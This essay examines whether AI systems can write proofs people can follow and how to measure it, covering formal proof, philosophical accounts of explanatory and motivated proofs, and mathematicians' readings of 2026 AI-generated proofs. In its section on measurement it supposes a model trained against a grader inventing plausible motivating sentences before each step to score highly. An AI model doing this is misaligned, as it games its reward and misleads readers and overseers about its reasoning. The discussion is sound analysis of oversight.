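# Can AI systems be made to write proofs and explanations that people can follow, and how can this be measured?

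## What does it mean to follow a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given other statements that its readers already accept. Mathematicians write proofs for one another in ordinary prose mixed with symbols, and for most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was to have another person read it. Programs called proof checkers can now go through a proof one inference at a time and confirm that it is correct without a human reader. AI systems, especially large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it), can now write proofs too. By 2026 such systems were proving new results, but experts often struggled to read the proofs, even when a checker had confirmed every step.

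Readers mean at least three things by "following" a proof. Whether AI systems can be made to write proofs and explanations that people can follow, and how to measure this, depends on which meaning we use.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

The strict definition of a proof is about a hundred years old and comes from the German mathematician David Hilbert. As Nesterov (2026) states it in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, ..., Aₙ in which every entry Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier entries, some statement Aⱼ and the statement that Aⱼ implies Aᵢ. The last entry is the theorem. To Nesterov's knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article written this way.

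Proofs in journals skip most steps. An author leaves out whatever the intended reader can fill in, and quotes known results without proving them. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student that each field has theorems and techniques that everyone accepts and anyone may cite, some with no known written source. He thought people were rather bad at checking formal correctness but quite good at sensing where a proof might be weak.

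A formal proof returns to Hilbert's standard and leaves the tedious part to a computer. The author writes both the statement and the argument in a precise language, so that a program can check every step. Much current work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, together with mathlib, its main shared library of definitions and theorems. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, explains that Lean's core program, the kernel, takes the tree of deductions behind a theorem and checks that it correctly derives the theorem from results already established. Later proofs can then use the theorem.

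Lean's kernel could itself contain a bug, and a bad enough one would let someone prove a contradiction, and from it any statement at all. A more common problem is that the formal statement is wrong. Somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean, and the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in the problem sets that researchers use to test theorem-proving systems, lists some ways the translation goes wrong. It may leave out a hypothesis, use natural numbers where the original problem uses integers, or be true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

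Names in formal code can also mislead readers. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example. Suppose a library defines IsPrime(p) to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. Lean will then correctly accept a proof that every such p leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 on division by 6. A reader who relies on the name will believe this of all primes, but it is false for 2 and 3. Real libraries contain milder examples. In mathlib, the range of n runs from 0 to n − 1, so anyone who reads a sum over that range as the sum up to n is off by one term. The Equational Theories report notes that only human review can catch such a mismatch. According to the Lean manual, the reader must also trust that nobody behind the imported libraries has deliberately changed the statement's meaning.

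### Where AI proofs come from

A language model learns to write proofs in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing, including textbooks, papers and online discussions of mathematics. The model learns how proofs are written and much of the mathematics in them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI tools succeed in mathematics because of this material, the theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries.

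The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics, this score, called the reward, may come from comparing the final answer with a known one, running a proof through Lean, or having a second model grade the argument. These rewards mostly measure correctness. Whether a person could follow the solution affects training only if developers find a way to score that too.

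### Three things a reader may want

A referee deciding whether a journal can print a theorem wants to be sure that each step holds. The legibility of a written solution is how easily a given reader can follow and check its steps. A mathematician who already believes the theorem may want to see why it is true, and an explanatory proof shows this. A student, or a researcher stuck on a neighbouring problem, may want to know how anyone could have thought of the argument. A motivated proof makes clear where each idea comes from.

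One text can satisfy the referee and leave the student with nothing. The formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers is enough to show it:

1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses mathematical induction, a rule for proving something about every natural number: show it for 1, then show that whenever it holds for some number k it also holds for k + 1. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, writes the argument out in a few lines. For n = 1 the sum is 1, and 1(2)/2 is also 1. Now suppose that the formula holds for k, so that the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2. The next number, k + 1, can be written as 2(k + 1)/2, and adding it gives

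[k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1)]/2 = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is the formula with k + 1 in place of n. Since it holds for 1 it holds for 2, hence for 3, and so on without end.

The other proof adds the numbers in pairs. *Counting Rocks! An Introduction to Combinatorics* (2021), a textbook, introduces the formula with the story that Carl Friedrich Gauss, while at elementary school, quickly worked out that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050. The first number is paired with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to n + 1. For Gauss's sum, 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and 3 + 98 all make 101. When n is even, there are n/2 pairs, so the total is n(n + 1)/2, or 50 × 101 for Gauss's sum. When n is odd, the middle number has no partner, but it equals (n + 1)/2, half of what a pair adds, so the formula still holds.

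The induction proof is very easy to check. The reader verifies one piece of arithmetic and one line of algebra, and the result then follows for infinitely many cases. The pairing proof requires slightly more trust. According to course notes from SUNY Geneseo, it relies on the words "and so forth", because the writer shows a few pairs and assumes that the pattern continues. Such assumptions can fail in subtle ways, and induction is a way to make them rigorous.

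The pairing proof shows why the formula is true better than the induction proof does. Each pair adds up to n + 1 and there are n/2 pairs, whereas in the induction proof both factors simply appear in the algebra. Gila Hanna, who writes on the teaching of proof, called the induction proof acceptable but denied that it shows why the sum is n(n + 1)/2. Lange, who quotes her, also mentions a small body of psychological studies which suggest that students generally feel the same about induction. But the philosopher James Robert Brown thought induction was probably more explanatory here than a diagram, because the passage from n to n + 1 is what best characterises the natural numbers.

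A proof by induction doesn't show how anyone could have found the formula. Mark Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, remarked that one usually has to discover a theorem before proving it by induction. A reader who had never seen n(n + 1)/2 could arrive at it by pairing, but might still wonder why anyone would think of folding the list in half. A teacher might explain that the addition would be easy if all the terms were equal, and that pairing each small term with its mirror image gives equal sums, because one falls short of the average by exactly as much as the other exceeds it. With that remark added, the proof is motivated as well as explanatory.

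The contrast is starker for the sum of the squares, 1 + 4 + 9 + ... + n². Lange proves by induction that it equals n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, using the same routine with more algebra. Pairing fails because the pairs no longer have equal sums: for n = 4, 1 + 16 is 17 but 4 + 9 is 13. A reader who has checked every line of the induction still cannot explain where the n/6 came from.

All of this depends on the reader. Someone who has never met induction cannot check the induction proof, while a professional understands both proofs at a glance and learns nothing from either. Readers differ even more in research. Thurston described a 1980 summer workshop at which mathematicians from several fields discussed his proof of a theorem about three-dimensional spaces. He could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, but the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand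 them. For other parts, the topologists would have needed the hour. Even among specialists, understanding also depends on the form of the explanation. Thurston estimated that a result one specialist can explain to another in minutes would take an hour to present in a talk and 15 or 20 pages to write up in a paper, which colleagues would need hours or days to read. A measurement of legibility therefore means little unless the researcher says who the readers were.

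### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians were arguing about what it means to follow a proof long before language models. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border differ. Appel and Haken proved this in June 1976 with the help of computers. Their own account describes the method, which extends a flawed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed local arrangements of countries such that every map must contain at least one of them, and showed that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. So no map needs five colours.

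Kempe's list had four arrangements. His argument failed for one of them, and the error went unnoticed for eleven years. Appel and Haken's final proof covered 1,482 arrangements and took 1,200 hours of computer time. They wrote that a person could check in a couple of months that the list was complete, but could not realistically check the rest of the proof by hand. The journal's referees checked that part by running an independent program.

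Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, and accounts differ as to why. Appel and Haken thought that people educated before fast computers found an argument weak if they could not check all of it by hand. According to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, some critics had expected so simple a statement to have a simple proof that explained why it was true, while others reasonably worried that programs contain mistakes. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt about the result and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

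Later events partly support Thurston. In 1995 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a more streamlined computer proof. Gonthier says this helped clear up most of the doubts, which suggests that the doubts had been real. But Thomas himself wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998 that the result was "not yet fully understood".

Gonthier later produced a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker of the same kind as Lean. To be sure that it proves the right theorem, a reader has to read only about 200 lines of definitions, and Coq checks the other 60,000 or so. This leaves very little doubt that the proof is correct. It is much less help to a reader who wants to understand why four colours suffice, because many of the proofs in it, as Gonthier himself says, look more like debugging scripts than mathematical arguments.

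Thurston concluded that mathematicians should stop counting theorems and judge their work by whether it helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. His essay is the testimony of one eminent mathematician, and other writers have relied on it heavily. *As Thurston Says*, which traces hundreds of citations of the essay, objects to drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations of famous mathematicians, whose opinions on their own practice are diverse and unstable. In 1994 Thurston considered formal proofs out of reach for the time being and mostly irrelevant, a judgement that is now out of date.

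### Why people want readable proofs from AI

One reason, which Tao takes up from Thurston, is human knowledge. Solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits, such as a new technique, students who learned it and eventually a textbook account. An AI system can supply the solution without these benefits. Tao thinks that mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understands well enough to explain. The Erdős problems database, a public collection of mathematical problems, already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to vouch for the work. His rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result should not publish it, even if they have a formal proof. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, opposes the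 use of language models on environmental and ethical grounds but agrees with Thurston that a mathematician's real product is human understanding. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports proofs found with AI, argues that the people who present and rely on such mathematics need to understand it.

The other reason is oversight, since people will have to judge the work of systems more capable than they are. Mathematics is a convenient place to study how to do this, because correctness is unusually clear-cut there. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) warns that mathematicians may end up rubber-stamping lists of machine proofs they can no longer understand.

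Formal proof can reduce the checking people have to do, but someone must still read the formal statements. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) proposes that AI systems engaged in consequential reasoning should state the claims on which a decision rests in machine-checkable form, not only as persuasive prose. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) adds that people can then spend the effort they save on judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. However, *Automation Without Understanding* accepts that verification consumes human mathematical capacity and does not replace it. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* notes that the libraries behind the formal statements eventually grow too large for anyone to read from end to end.

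Much reasoning has no easy check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, gives the example of deciding whether an exponential or a logistic law better describes a growth process. Judging that choice takes roughly as much competence as making it, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Fluent writing can hinder an overseer in this position as well as help. Tao observes that a proof can be too slick, making the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so the reader can't tell where to slow down. The reader then learns less from a correct proof, and may pass over the one step that needed checking in a wrong one.

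## What makes a proof explain its result, and what makes it motivated?

Many readers find that pairing the numbers explains the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n, while induction only confirms it. It is hard to say what makes the difference. The distinction is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* quotes Aristotle, who thought that we know a thing scientifically only when we know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. The recent debate began with a 1978 paper by Steiner, who wrote in its opening lines that mathematicians "routinely distinguish proofs that merely demonstrate from proofs which explain" (quoted in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*).

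Philosophers have since proposed several accounts of the difference. Some look for it in the proof and others in the reader, so they disagree about what a score for explanation would have to measure.

### Explanation as a property of the proof

Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof relies on a characterising property of something the theorem mentions. In the accompanying test, which Gijsbers quotes, the theorem should fail if we substitute a different object of the same kind in the proof. We should also be able to see how the theorem changes as we vary the object.

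In his 1999 note, Steiner applied the test to Pythagoras's theorem, using a proof from the mathematician George Pólya. A line drawn from the right angle of a triangle to the longest side, meeting it at a right angle, cuts the triangle into two smaller ones with the same shape as the whole. The longest sides of the small triangles are a and b, the two shorter sides of the original, whose longest side is c. Since all three triangles have the same shape, the area of each is the same fraction m of the square on its longest side. The two small areas add up to the large one, so ma² + mb² = mc², and dividing by m gives the theorem. Only a right-angled triangle splits up in this way. If we make the right angle larger or smaller and try the same division, some area is left over, and calculating it gives the law of cosines, the more general rule for any triangle. Steiner thought that most of the usual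 proofs of the theorem fail this test.

For the sum formula, Gijsbers sets out the pairing proof in a version that avoids the leftover middle number. Write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath:

1 + 2 + ... + n

n + (n − 1) + ... + 1

Every column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. If we change the numbers to 3, 7, 11 and 15, every column adds up to 18, so the total is 4 × 18/2 = 36. The argument fails for the squares, because their columns don't all have the same sum. Putting new numbers into the induction proof doesn't produce a new formula. This is why Steiner counts the two-row proof as explanatory but not the induction proof.

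Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, point out that a characterising property has to be unique to an object within some family, and that Steiner never defines a family. This matters even for the sum formula. In an arithmetic progression, a list that goes up by equal steps, the columns always have equal sums. If the family is the arithmetic progressions, equal column sums don't distinguish one list from another. If the family is all finite lists of numbers, they single out the symmetrical ones, which include 1, 2, 5, 6 as well as 1, 2, 3, 4. A defender of Steiner can reply that the wider family is the natural choice because it includes both lists for which the proof works and lists for which it fails. That seems right here, but someone still had to choose the family. Hafner and Mancosu, in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, go further and describe a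 proof that they consider explanatory but argue Steiner's theory cannot account for.

Lange has a separate argument that proofs by induction don't explain their results, which needs no theory of explanation. Suppose the usual induction explains why the formula holds for every n. Then the fact that it holds for 1 is part of the reason it holds for 5. But we could also start by checking the case of 5, then show that if the formula holds for a number, it also holds for the next one up and the next one down. If that proof explains as much as the usual one, the fact that the formula holds for 5 is part of the reason it holds for 1. Explanations can't be circular, so neither proof explains the formula. Baker replies in *Mathematical induction and explanation* that the weak point is the claim that the two proofs are equally explanatory. That claim is open to doubt, because the proof from 5 needs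 an additional downward step and nothing about the formula makes 5 a natural place to begin.

Induction is more likely to count as explanatory on the account Philip Kitcher developed in the 1980s. Kitcher thought that we explain things by unifying them, deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a template with blanks and rules for filling them in, and stricter rules make a better pattern. An argument explains if it belongs to the collection of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. Induction is one template that proves a vast number of formulas, while writing a sum in two rows has a stricter template but works for comparatively few. Lange quotes Kitcher among the philosophers who consider induction explanatory.

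Some very general methods explain very little, which is a problem for Kitcher's account. Alfred Tarski found a mechanical procedure that decides the truth of any statement about the real numbers written with only addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical words. This single pattern covers an enormous range of theorems, but Hafner and Mancosu object that nobody would look to its output for explanations. Kitcher can reply that loose patterns don't count for much. That excludes trivial templates that anything fits, but Tarski's procedure prescribes every step, so it is hard to see how the reply helps.

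Lange's own account, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), is that a proof explains a result when it exploits a feature of the problem similar to the one that stands out in the result. For example, typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number such as 123321 or 159951. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are multiples of 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but it still looks like a coincidence. An algebraic proof uses the fact that the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, which makes the six-digit number 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 is 33 × 37, every such number is a multiple of 37. The result is striking because all sixteen numbers share a property, and the algebra derives that property from another one they share.

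The formula n(n + 1)/2 perhaps stands out because it is half of a product. The two-row proof shows the product as n columns that each sum to n + 1, and the halves as two equal rows, whereas induction shows neither. But another reader may be struck that the same formula works for both even and odd n. For that reader, folding the list in half explains less than the two-row proof, because it needs a separate remark about the middle number when n is odd. Induction looks better than before, because it never mentions even or odd. One could object that explanation now depends on what a reader happens to notice. Lange accepts that what stands out can depend on the context. Once we have chosen a feature, however, whether a proof exploits it depends on the proof. If nothing about a theorem stands out, he thinks, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof.

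### Explanation as an effect on the reader

In *Functional Explanation in Mathematics*, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos (2021) adopt the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that an explanation is whatever produces understanding in the right circumstances and in the right way. They combine this with a simple psychological model in which people can keep only a few things in mind at once. What people learn from a proof therefore depends on which parts they attend to, how they organise these parts, and whether they can connect them with what they already know. A characterising property, a familiar pattern or a salient feature helps with all three. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos therefore regard the earlier accounts as lists of things that make understanding more likely, not as definitions of explanation.

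On their account, which proof of the sum formula explains more depends partly on the reader. The two-row proof should explain more to most pupils, because two rows of numbers are easy to take in as one picture and most pupils already know how to add columns. Someone who thinks of the natural numbers as Brown does may understand the formula better through induction. Hanna and Brown could both be right about different readers.

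Understanding in this sense is well-organised knowledge, and it shows in what readers can do with that knowledge, whatever they feel. People often believe they have understood something when they haven't, so a smooth and confident text that leaves readers with only that impression does not count as an explanation. This makes the account only as useful as our tests of understanding. Some researchers have asked mathematicians directly which proofs explain, which gives a different kind of evidence.

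The reader's knowledge also matters in a formal account of explanation that doesn't draw on psychology. Halpern, a computer scientist, wanted a definition that would cover questions such as why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that 4373 = 62² + 23². Another is that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and that all such primes are sums of two squares. Halpern had previously helped develop a definition in which what counts as an explanation depends on what a person knows. It fails for mathematics because mathematical facts hold in every possible world, so under the definition everyone already knows them, and a fact you already know can't be part of an explanation for you. His solution is to allow "impossible" worlds in which mathematical truths fail, so that a person can be unsure whether 4373 is prime.

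If explanation is whatever produces understanding, it need not be a proof. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* defends this conclusion on other grounds and calls the opposite view "proof chauvinism". Its main case is Galois theory, which explains which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula. Philosophers have often looked for that explanation in one particular proof, which the paper argues is a mistake. An AI system that answers a mathematician's question with a picture, a well-chosen example or a new definition may explain a great deal without producing anything for Lean to check.

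### Carleman's inequality, with and without motivation

A reader can see why a theorem is true and still have no idea how anyone came up with the proof. According to the blog post *explanations of mathematical explanation*, Steiner considered and rejected the view that a proof explains a result if someone could have discovered the result through it. The post adds that we often discover a fact first and hope to explain it later.

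Pólya wrote the classic discussion of where proofs come from, a 1949 paper called *With, or Without, Motivation?*. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, credit it with introducing the idea of a motivated proof. Its example is an inequality that Torsten Carleman proved in 1923. Take non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, ..., not all zero, whose sum is finite. Then

a₁ + √(a₁a₂) + ∛(a₁a₂a₃) + ... < e(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ...),

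where e is the constant 2.718..., and no smaller constant would do. The terms on the left are geometric means: multiply the first n numbers together and take the nth root. The proof needs one standard fact, the AM-GM inequality, which states that the geometric mean of some numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. For 1 and 9 the geometric mean is 3 and the average is 5. The two are equal only when all the numbers are equal.

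The short proof begins with a definition. Let

cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ/nⁿ⁻¹,

so that c₁ = 2, c₂ = 9/2 and c₃ = 64/9. Multiplying the first n of these together gives (n + 1)ⁿ, because everything else cancels, so their geometric mean is n + 1. The geometric mean of a₁, ..., aₙ is therefore the geometric mean of a₁c₁, ..., aₙcₙ divided by n + 1. By AM-GM it is at most

(a₁c₁ + ... + aₙcₙ)/(n(n + 1)).

Now add this up over all n. The number aₖcₖ appears from n = k onwards, multiplied in total by

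1/(k(k + 1)) + 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) + ... = 1/k.

The last step works because 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so everything in the sum cancels except the initial 1/k. The coefficient of aₖ is therefore cₖ/k = (1 + 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than e, and this completes the proof.

Every line is easy to check, but nothing leads up to the definition of cₙ. Gowers, a mathematician who works on automatic theorem proving, calls a step like this a rabbit out of a hat. Pólya argued that a step should not only be right but also look right to the reader when it appears.

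*The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class*, a textbook on inequalities, retells Pólya's proof as a search. The natural first attempt is to apply AM-GM directly to the numbers aₖ. The number a₁ then appears in every average, with the coefficient 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite, so the attempt proves nothing. The reason for the failure is a useful clue. AM-GM loses little when the numbers are nearly equal, but numbers with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so we have been using it where it is wasteful. Perhaps we can multiply each aₖ by some factor cₖ that makes the products more nearly equal, and divide the factors out again afterwards. Nobody yet knows what the factors should be, so we leave them unspecified and repeat the calculation. The coefficient of aₖ is now

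cₖ × [1/(kGₖ) + 1/((k + 1)Gₖ₊₁) + ...],

where Gⱼ is the geometric mean of c₁, ..., cⱼ. We need factors that keep this from growing without limit as k increases.

The infinite sum in the brackets is the obstacle. According to the textbook, we can work out only a few sums of this sort exactly, and the simplest has terms 1/(j(j + 1)). To get it, we need Gⱼ to equal j + 1. The product of the first j factors must then be (j + 1)ʲ. Dividing each product by the one before gives the strange formula for cₖ, which therefore solves an equation we had good reason to write down.

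This version still relies on a convenient choice, and it doesn't explain why that choice should lead to e, the best possible constant. A rough calculation helps. Suppose cₖ = kᵖ for some power p. The geometric mean of the numbers from 1 to j is about j/e when j is large, and the coefficient of aₖ comes out close to eᵖ/p for large k. This is about 3.30 for p = 1/2 and 3.69 for p = 2, and it is smallest at p = 1, where it is exactly e. So the factors ought to grow in proportion to k. The factors in the short proof do this, since cₖ is close to ek, and they also make the sums come out exactly. This calculation makes the proof better motivated, which suggests that motivation comes in degrees.

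### What a motivated proof has to supply

Rebecca Morris (2020), in *Motivated Proofs*, calls a proof motivated if and only if mathematicians can identify both the task each step is meant to perform and where the step could reasonably have come from. The proof doesn't have to report how its author really found it, because a plausible route is enough. The short proof of Carleman's inequality arguably meets the condition about tasks, at least on a second reading, when it is clear that cₙ is there to make the sums cancel, but it fails the condition about origins.

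Morris values such proofs because they promote understanding, pass on mathematical resources that readers can use elsewhere, and stimulate new discoveries. Carleman's inequality illustrates the second reason. A reader learns a fact about one sequence from the short proof, but learns from the search that an inequality which is too weak may become strong enough if we first rearrange the problem to bring it close to the case of equality. *The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class* singles this out as the insight to keep from Pólya's proof and says that it also works in many simpler situations.

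Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, defines a motivated proof more loosely, as a presentation of a proof that "makes transparent where the ideas come from". He complains that much of the literature is full of definitions and lemmas that become useful only long after they appear. Morris's conditions don't mention this delay, and a patient reader could satisfy them by working backwards from the end, but for Gowers the order of presentation matters. He also applies the word "motivated" to the presentation, so one write-up of an argument can be motivated and another not, as with the two versions of Pólya's proof.

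Gowers argues that unmotivated writing is bad training data for AI systems as well as bad for people learning to do research, which is a reason for wanting motivated proofs that Morris does not list. His group is building a database of proofs generated from a fixed set of natural moves. Frieder and colleagues, including Gowers, make the same case at greater length. The datasets they reviewed mostly pair a statement with its finished proof and leave out the conjectures, counterexamples and analogies that mathematicians go through on the way. They argue that motivated proofs would give models a better signal about how to find proofs, but they do not report an experiment that tests this.

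### How the properties come apart

The sixteen divisions by 37 are very easy to check, but they don't explain why the result is true. Similarly, the equation 4373 = 62² + 23² is a complete proof that 4373 is a sum of two squares, but it doesn't explain why 4373 can be written this way when 4371 cannot.

A proof can also explain without being motivated. Cauchy's inequality for two pairs of numbers says that (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² is never larger than (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²). One way to prove it is to write down the identity

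(a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)²

and check it by multiplying out. The two sides of the inequality differ by a square, and a square can't be negative. We can even see when they are equal, namely when a₁b₂ = a₂b₁, so that the two pairs are in proportion. This is about as good an explanation as one could ask for, but the identity itself is a rabbit. *The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class* shows how to find it, in a form that works for lists of any length. It begins with the difference between the two sides and rewrites it so that its symmetry is plain to see, after which the squares appear almost by themselves.

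The induction proof that the first n positive integers sum to n(n + 1)/2 is motivated by Morris's definition, even though Steiner and Lange deny that it explains the result. Once we have the formula, induction is an obvious method to try. Every step has a clear task and comes from a method that students learn early on. Morris's definition concerns only the steps of a proof, not where the theorem came from.

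Motivating a proof usually makes it longer. Pólya's search contains everything in the short proof, along with a failed attempt, a diagnosis of why it failed and a calculation with unknown factors. Referees who only want to know whether Carleman's inequality is true will find out faster from the short proof, which has fewer places to look for a mistake. If a model learns to write proofs that are quick to check, it may well learn to leave out the motivation a student needs.

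### Where to look when measuring

Steiner's account suggests that we could score a proof from its text by replacing the objects in the argument with others of the same family and seeing whether a new theorem results. Steiner ended his 1999 note by saying he would like to know whether his idea could be made formal. One obstacle is that the family is undefined, so the score would depend on who chose it. On Kitcher's account, we could not score a proof by examining it alone, because we would have to compare whole collections of arguments. On Lange's account, a reader would first have to say what is striking about the theorem, and the proof could then be judged on its own.

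The functional account requires readers throughout. Morris's definition does too, because it depends on what mathematicians can identify, but it is easy to turn into questions. For each step, one can ask a reader what the step is for and how someone might have thought of it. The answers will vary with the reader's field.

If Inglis and Mejía-Ramos are right, characterising properties and salient features are proxies for understanding, meaning that they stand in for it and are easier to measure. A proxy may work well on proofs that people wrote for one another but fail once a model is trained to score highly on it. This is especially likely with motivation. A model could put a sentence before every step saying why it is natural, and a grader that looked for such sentences would give the proof a high score. The model may invent these reasons, since Morris asks only where a step could reasonably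 have come from. But the grader can't tell from the presence of a sentence whether any mathematician in that position would have thought of the step.

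## What do mathematicians find when they read AI proofs?

In 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems, and mathematicians started reading the proofs. Their opinions come from papers, blog posts and interviews, so they reflect only those who chose to read the proofs and had something to say about them. Other mathematicians would rather not read them. The blog post *End of Civilization News* quotes Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as saying that he avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can.

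### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős used a square grid. From a point well inside an ordinary grid, twelve steps of length 5 lead to another grid point, for example 5 across, or 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 therefore puts the point at distance 1 from twelve others. Bigger grids allow lengths with more such steps, but the number of steps grows very slowly, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs, for some fixed δ greater than 0 and infinitely many n.

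Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model's proof replaces these with more complicated number systems that behave like grids in many dimensions. Such a grid can contain far more steps of length 1 in every coordinate, and these steps keep length 1 when we project the points onto a plane.

Nine mathematicians published their own version of the proof alongside the announcement, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their complete proof takes about five pages and is built around two lemmas. They say the new ingredient was letting the dimension grow without limit, and they trace the other ideas to work by number theorists.

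They also simplified the argument. The construction needs prime numbers that split into many factors in the larger number systems. The AI proof used many primes and had to balance their number against the complexity of the number system. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a high power of a single prime is enough. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". The AI proof also built its number systems from layers of degree 3, although layers of degree 2 are easier to write down, and the mathematicians could not tell why it used degree 3. The model's chain of thought, the working text it produced before its answer, contains only a remark that 2 might bring "nuisances".

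The same chain of thought is more helpful about the main idea, because it includes the reasoning that a motivated proof should give its reader. The reasoning is that the best arrangements might need number systems of enormous degree, that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields therefore deserve a closer look.

Other people could build on the result almost at once. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin found an explicit construction with about n^1.014 unit distances. The nine authors' simpler argument gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. According to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), a public discussion of the best exponent began on 21 May. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes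 two older theorems without proof.

Few AI proofs have had this much checking and editing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof, and that OpenAI showed it to outside experts before the announcement. People had already improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, before these experts read it.

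### What a human audit could establish

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, in fields from geometry to quantum information. A model found the arguments and helped people prepare the manuscripts. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reports by reviewers who had read at least one of the ten chapters. None of the reports identifies a serious error in a main result that has held up under later checking.

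The reviewers did not fully verify all ten proofs. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not rederive every estimate behind it. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have one report each. The two reviewers of Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about volumes, disagreed. One asked for minor revisions. The other found no counterexample but asked for major revisions because several passages were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", which seems right, since calling it wrong or fully checked would hide what the reviewers disagreed about.

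Human readers made a mistake too. An early audit of Chapter 6, to which the two authors contributed, reported an error in a formula about the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the symbol's meaning from failure to success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but did not apply to the original, so the auditors withdrew it.

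Later research provides another kind of evidence. Chapter 3 constructs a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had long sought. Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used its method to construct new examples. People have to understand a good deal of a method to adapt it, so this is better evidence that they can follow the proof than a report that finds no error. Chapter 7 shows that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a later paper by Song claims a much stronger theorem. If Song's theorem is right and the definitions match, the AI's result is also true, but a reader could learn this without reading the AI's manuscript.

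The audit also has weaknesses. Its authors helped organise and write the reports they assess, and they used generative AI to prepare the article. They warn that the 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers. The reviewers mainly checked whether the proofs were correct and did not test what readers learned from them.

### The Navier–Stokes manuscript

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September OpenAI released a 166-page claimed proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the manuscript came with 616,000 lines of Lean, and that nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages.

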